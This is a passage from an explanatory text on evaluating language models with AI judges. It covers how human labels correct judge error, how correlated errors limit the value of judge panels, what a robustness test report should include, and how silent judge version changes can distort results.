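The last figure assumes that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent. All four figures are approximate. Those in the last column assume that the judge has scored far more answers than people have labelled. In this example, using the same prompts in both conditions saves more labels than using the judge does. A gap of 0.10 would need about a quarter as many labels if the variances stayed the same.

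In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 0.1 for a single pass rate. The observed rate in that example equals the judge's false positive rate, so the estimated true rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 0.7, their formula gives an interval about 0.17 wide.

The saving in labels can also be close to zero. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which gives a saving of about 3% when squared. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more capable than the tested model, no correction method can save more than half of the labels.

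### Using several judges

Adding judges looks like a cheap alternative to human labels, but it helps little if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine language models from seven developers. If k judges have an average correlation of c between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent votes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. On RewardBench, they were worth 2.0. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench items and the best single judge on 95.5%, although finding the best judge requires labels.

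Even among unanimous verdicts on the sentence test, 9% disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of these verdicts were on ambiguous items, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members. In that study, errors correlated more strongly within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between within-family and between-family correlations, and the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers.

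In a robustness test, averaging scores across a panel of judges reduces independent noise but does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If every judge deducts 0.8 points for typos in the prompt, the panel's average also drops by 0.8 points. The control scores show this effect for each judge separately. A second judge is most useful when it has a different base model from the tested model and was not used to train it. If the two judges' scores then show gaps with opposite signs, at least one judge is wrong, and the experimenter needs to collect labels before publishing.

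### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for judge-based evaluations covers the correction method, the source of the labels, the judge's error rates and what the confidence intervals include. With the controls added, a report on a robustness test should give:

- the exact version of the judge, its instructions and input format, and whether anyone used it to train a tested model
- which prompt the judge saw next to each answer
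- the average score for each combination of answer and prompt, in points, with the drop rate at most as an addition
- the spread of scores between repeated answers to the clean prompt
- how many perturbed prompts people checked, and how many no longer made the same request
- the number of human labels and the judge's TPR and FPR in each condition, with intervals
- the corrected gap alongside the uncorrected one.

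If TPR − FPR is low or differs clearly between conditions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favourable result.

A provider can replace the judge model without changing its name, so a change of version is easy to overlook. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* had an old and a new version of the same judge grade 48 proposals. About half received the same score from both, but where the scores differed, the new version's was usually higher. Scoring a robustness test's clean answers before such an update and its perturbed answers afterwards could therefore hide a real drop in quality.

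Publishing the answers and human labels along with the scores reduces this problem. The labels don't depend on the judge, so other researchers can run a newer judge on the same answers and recalculate the correction without paying for new labels.
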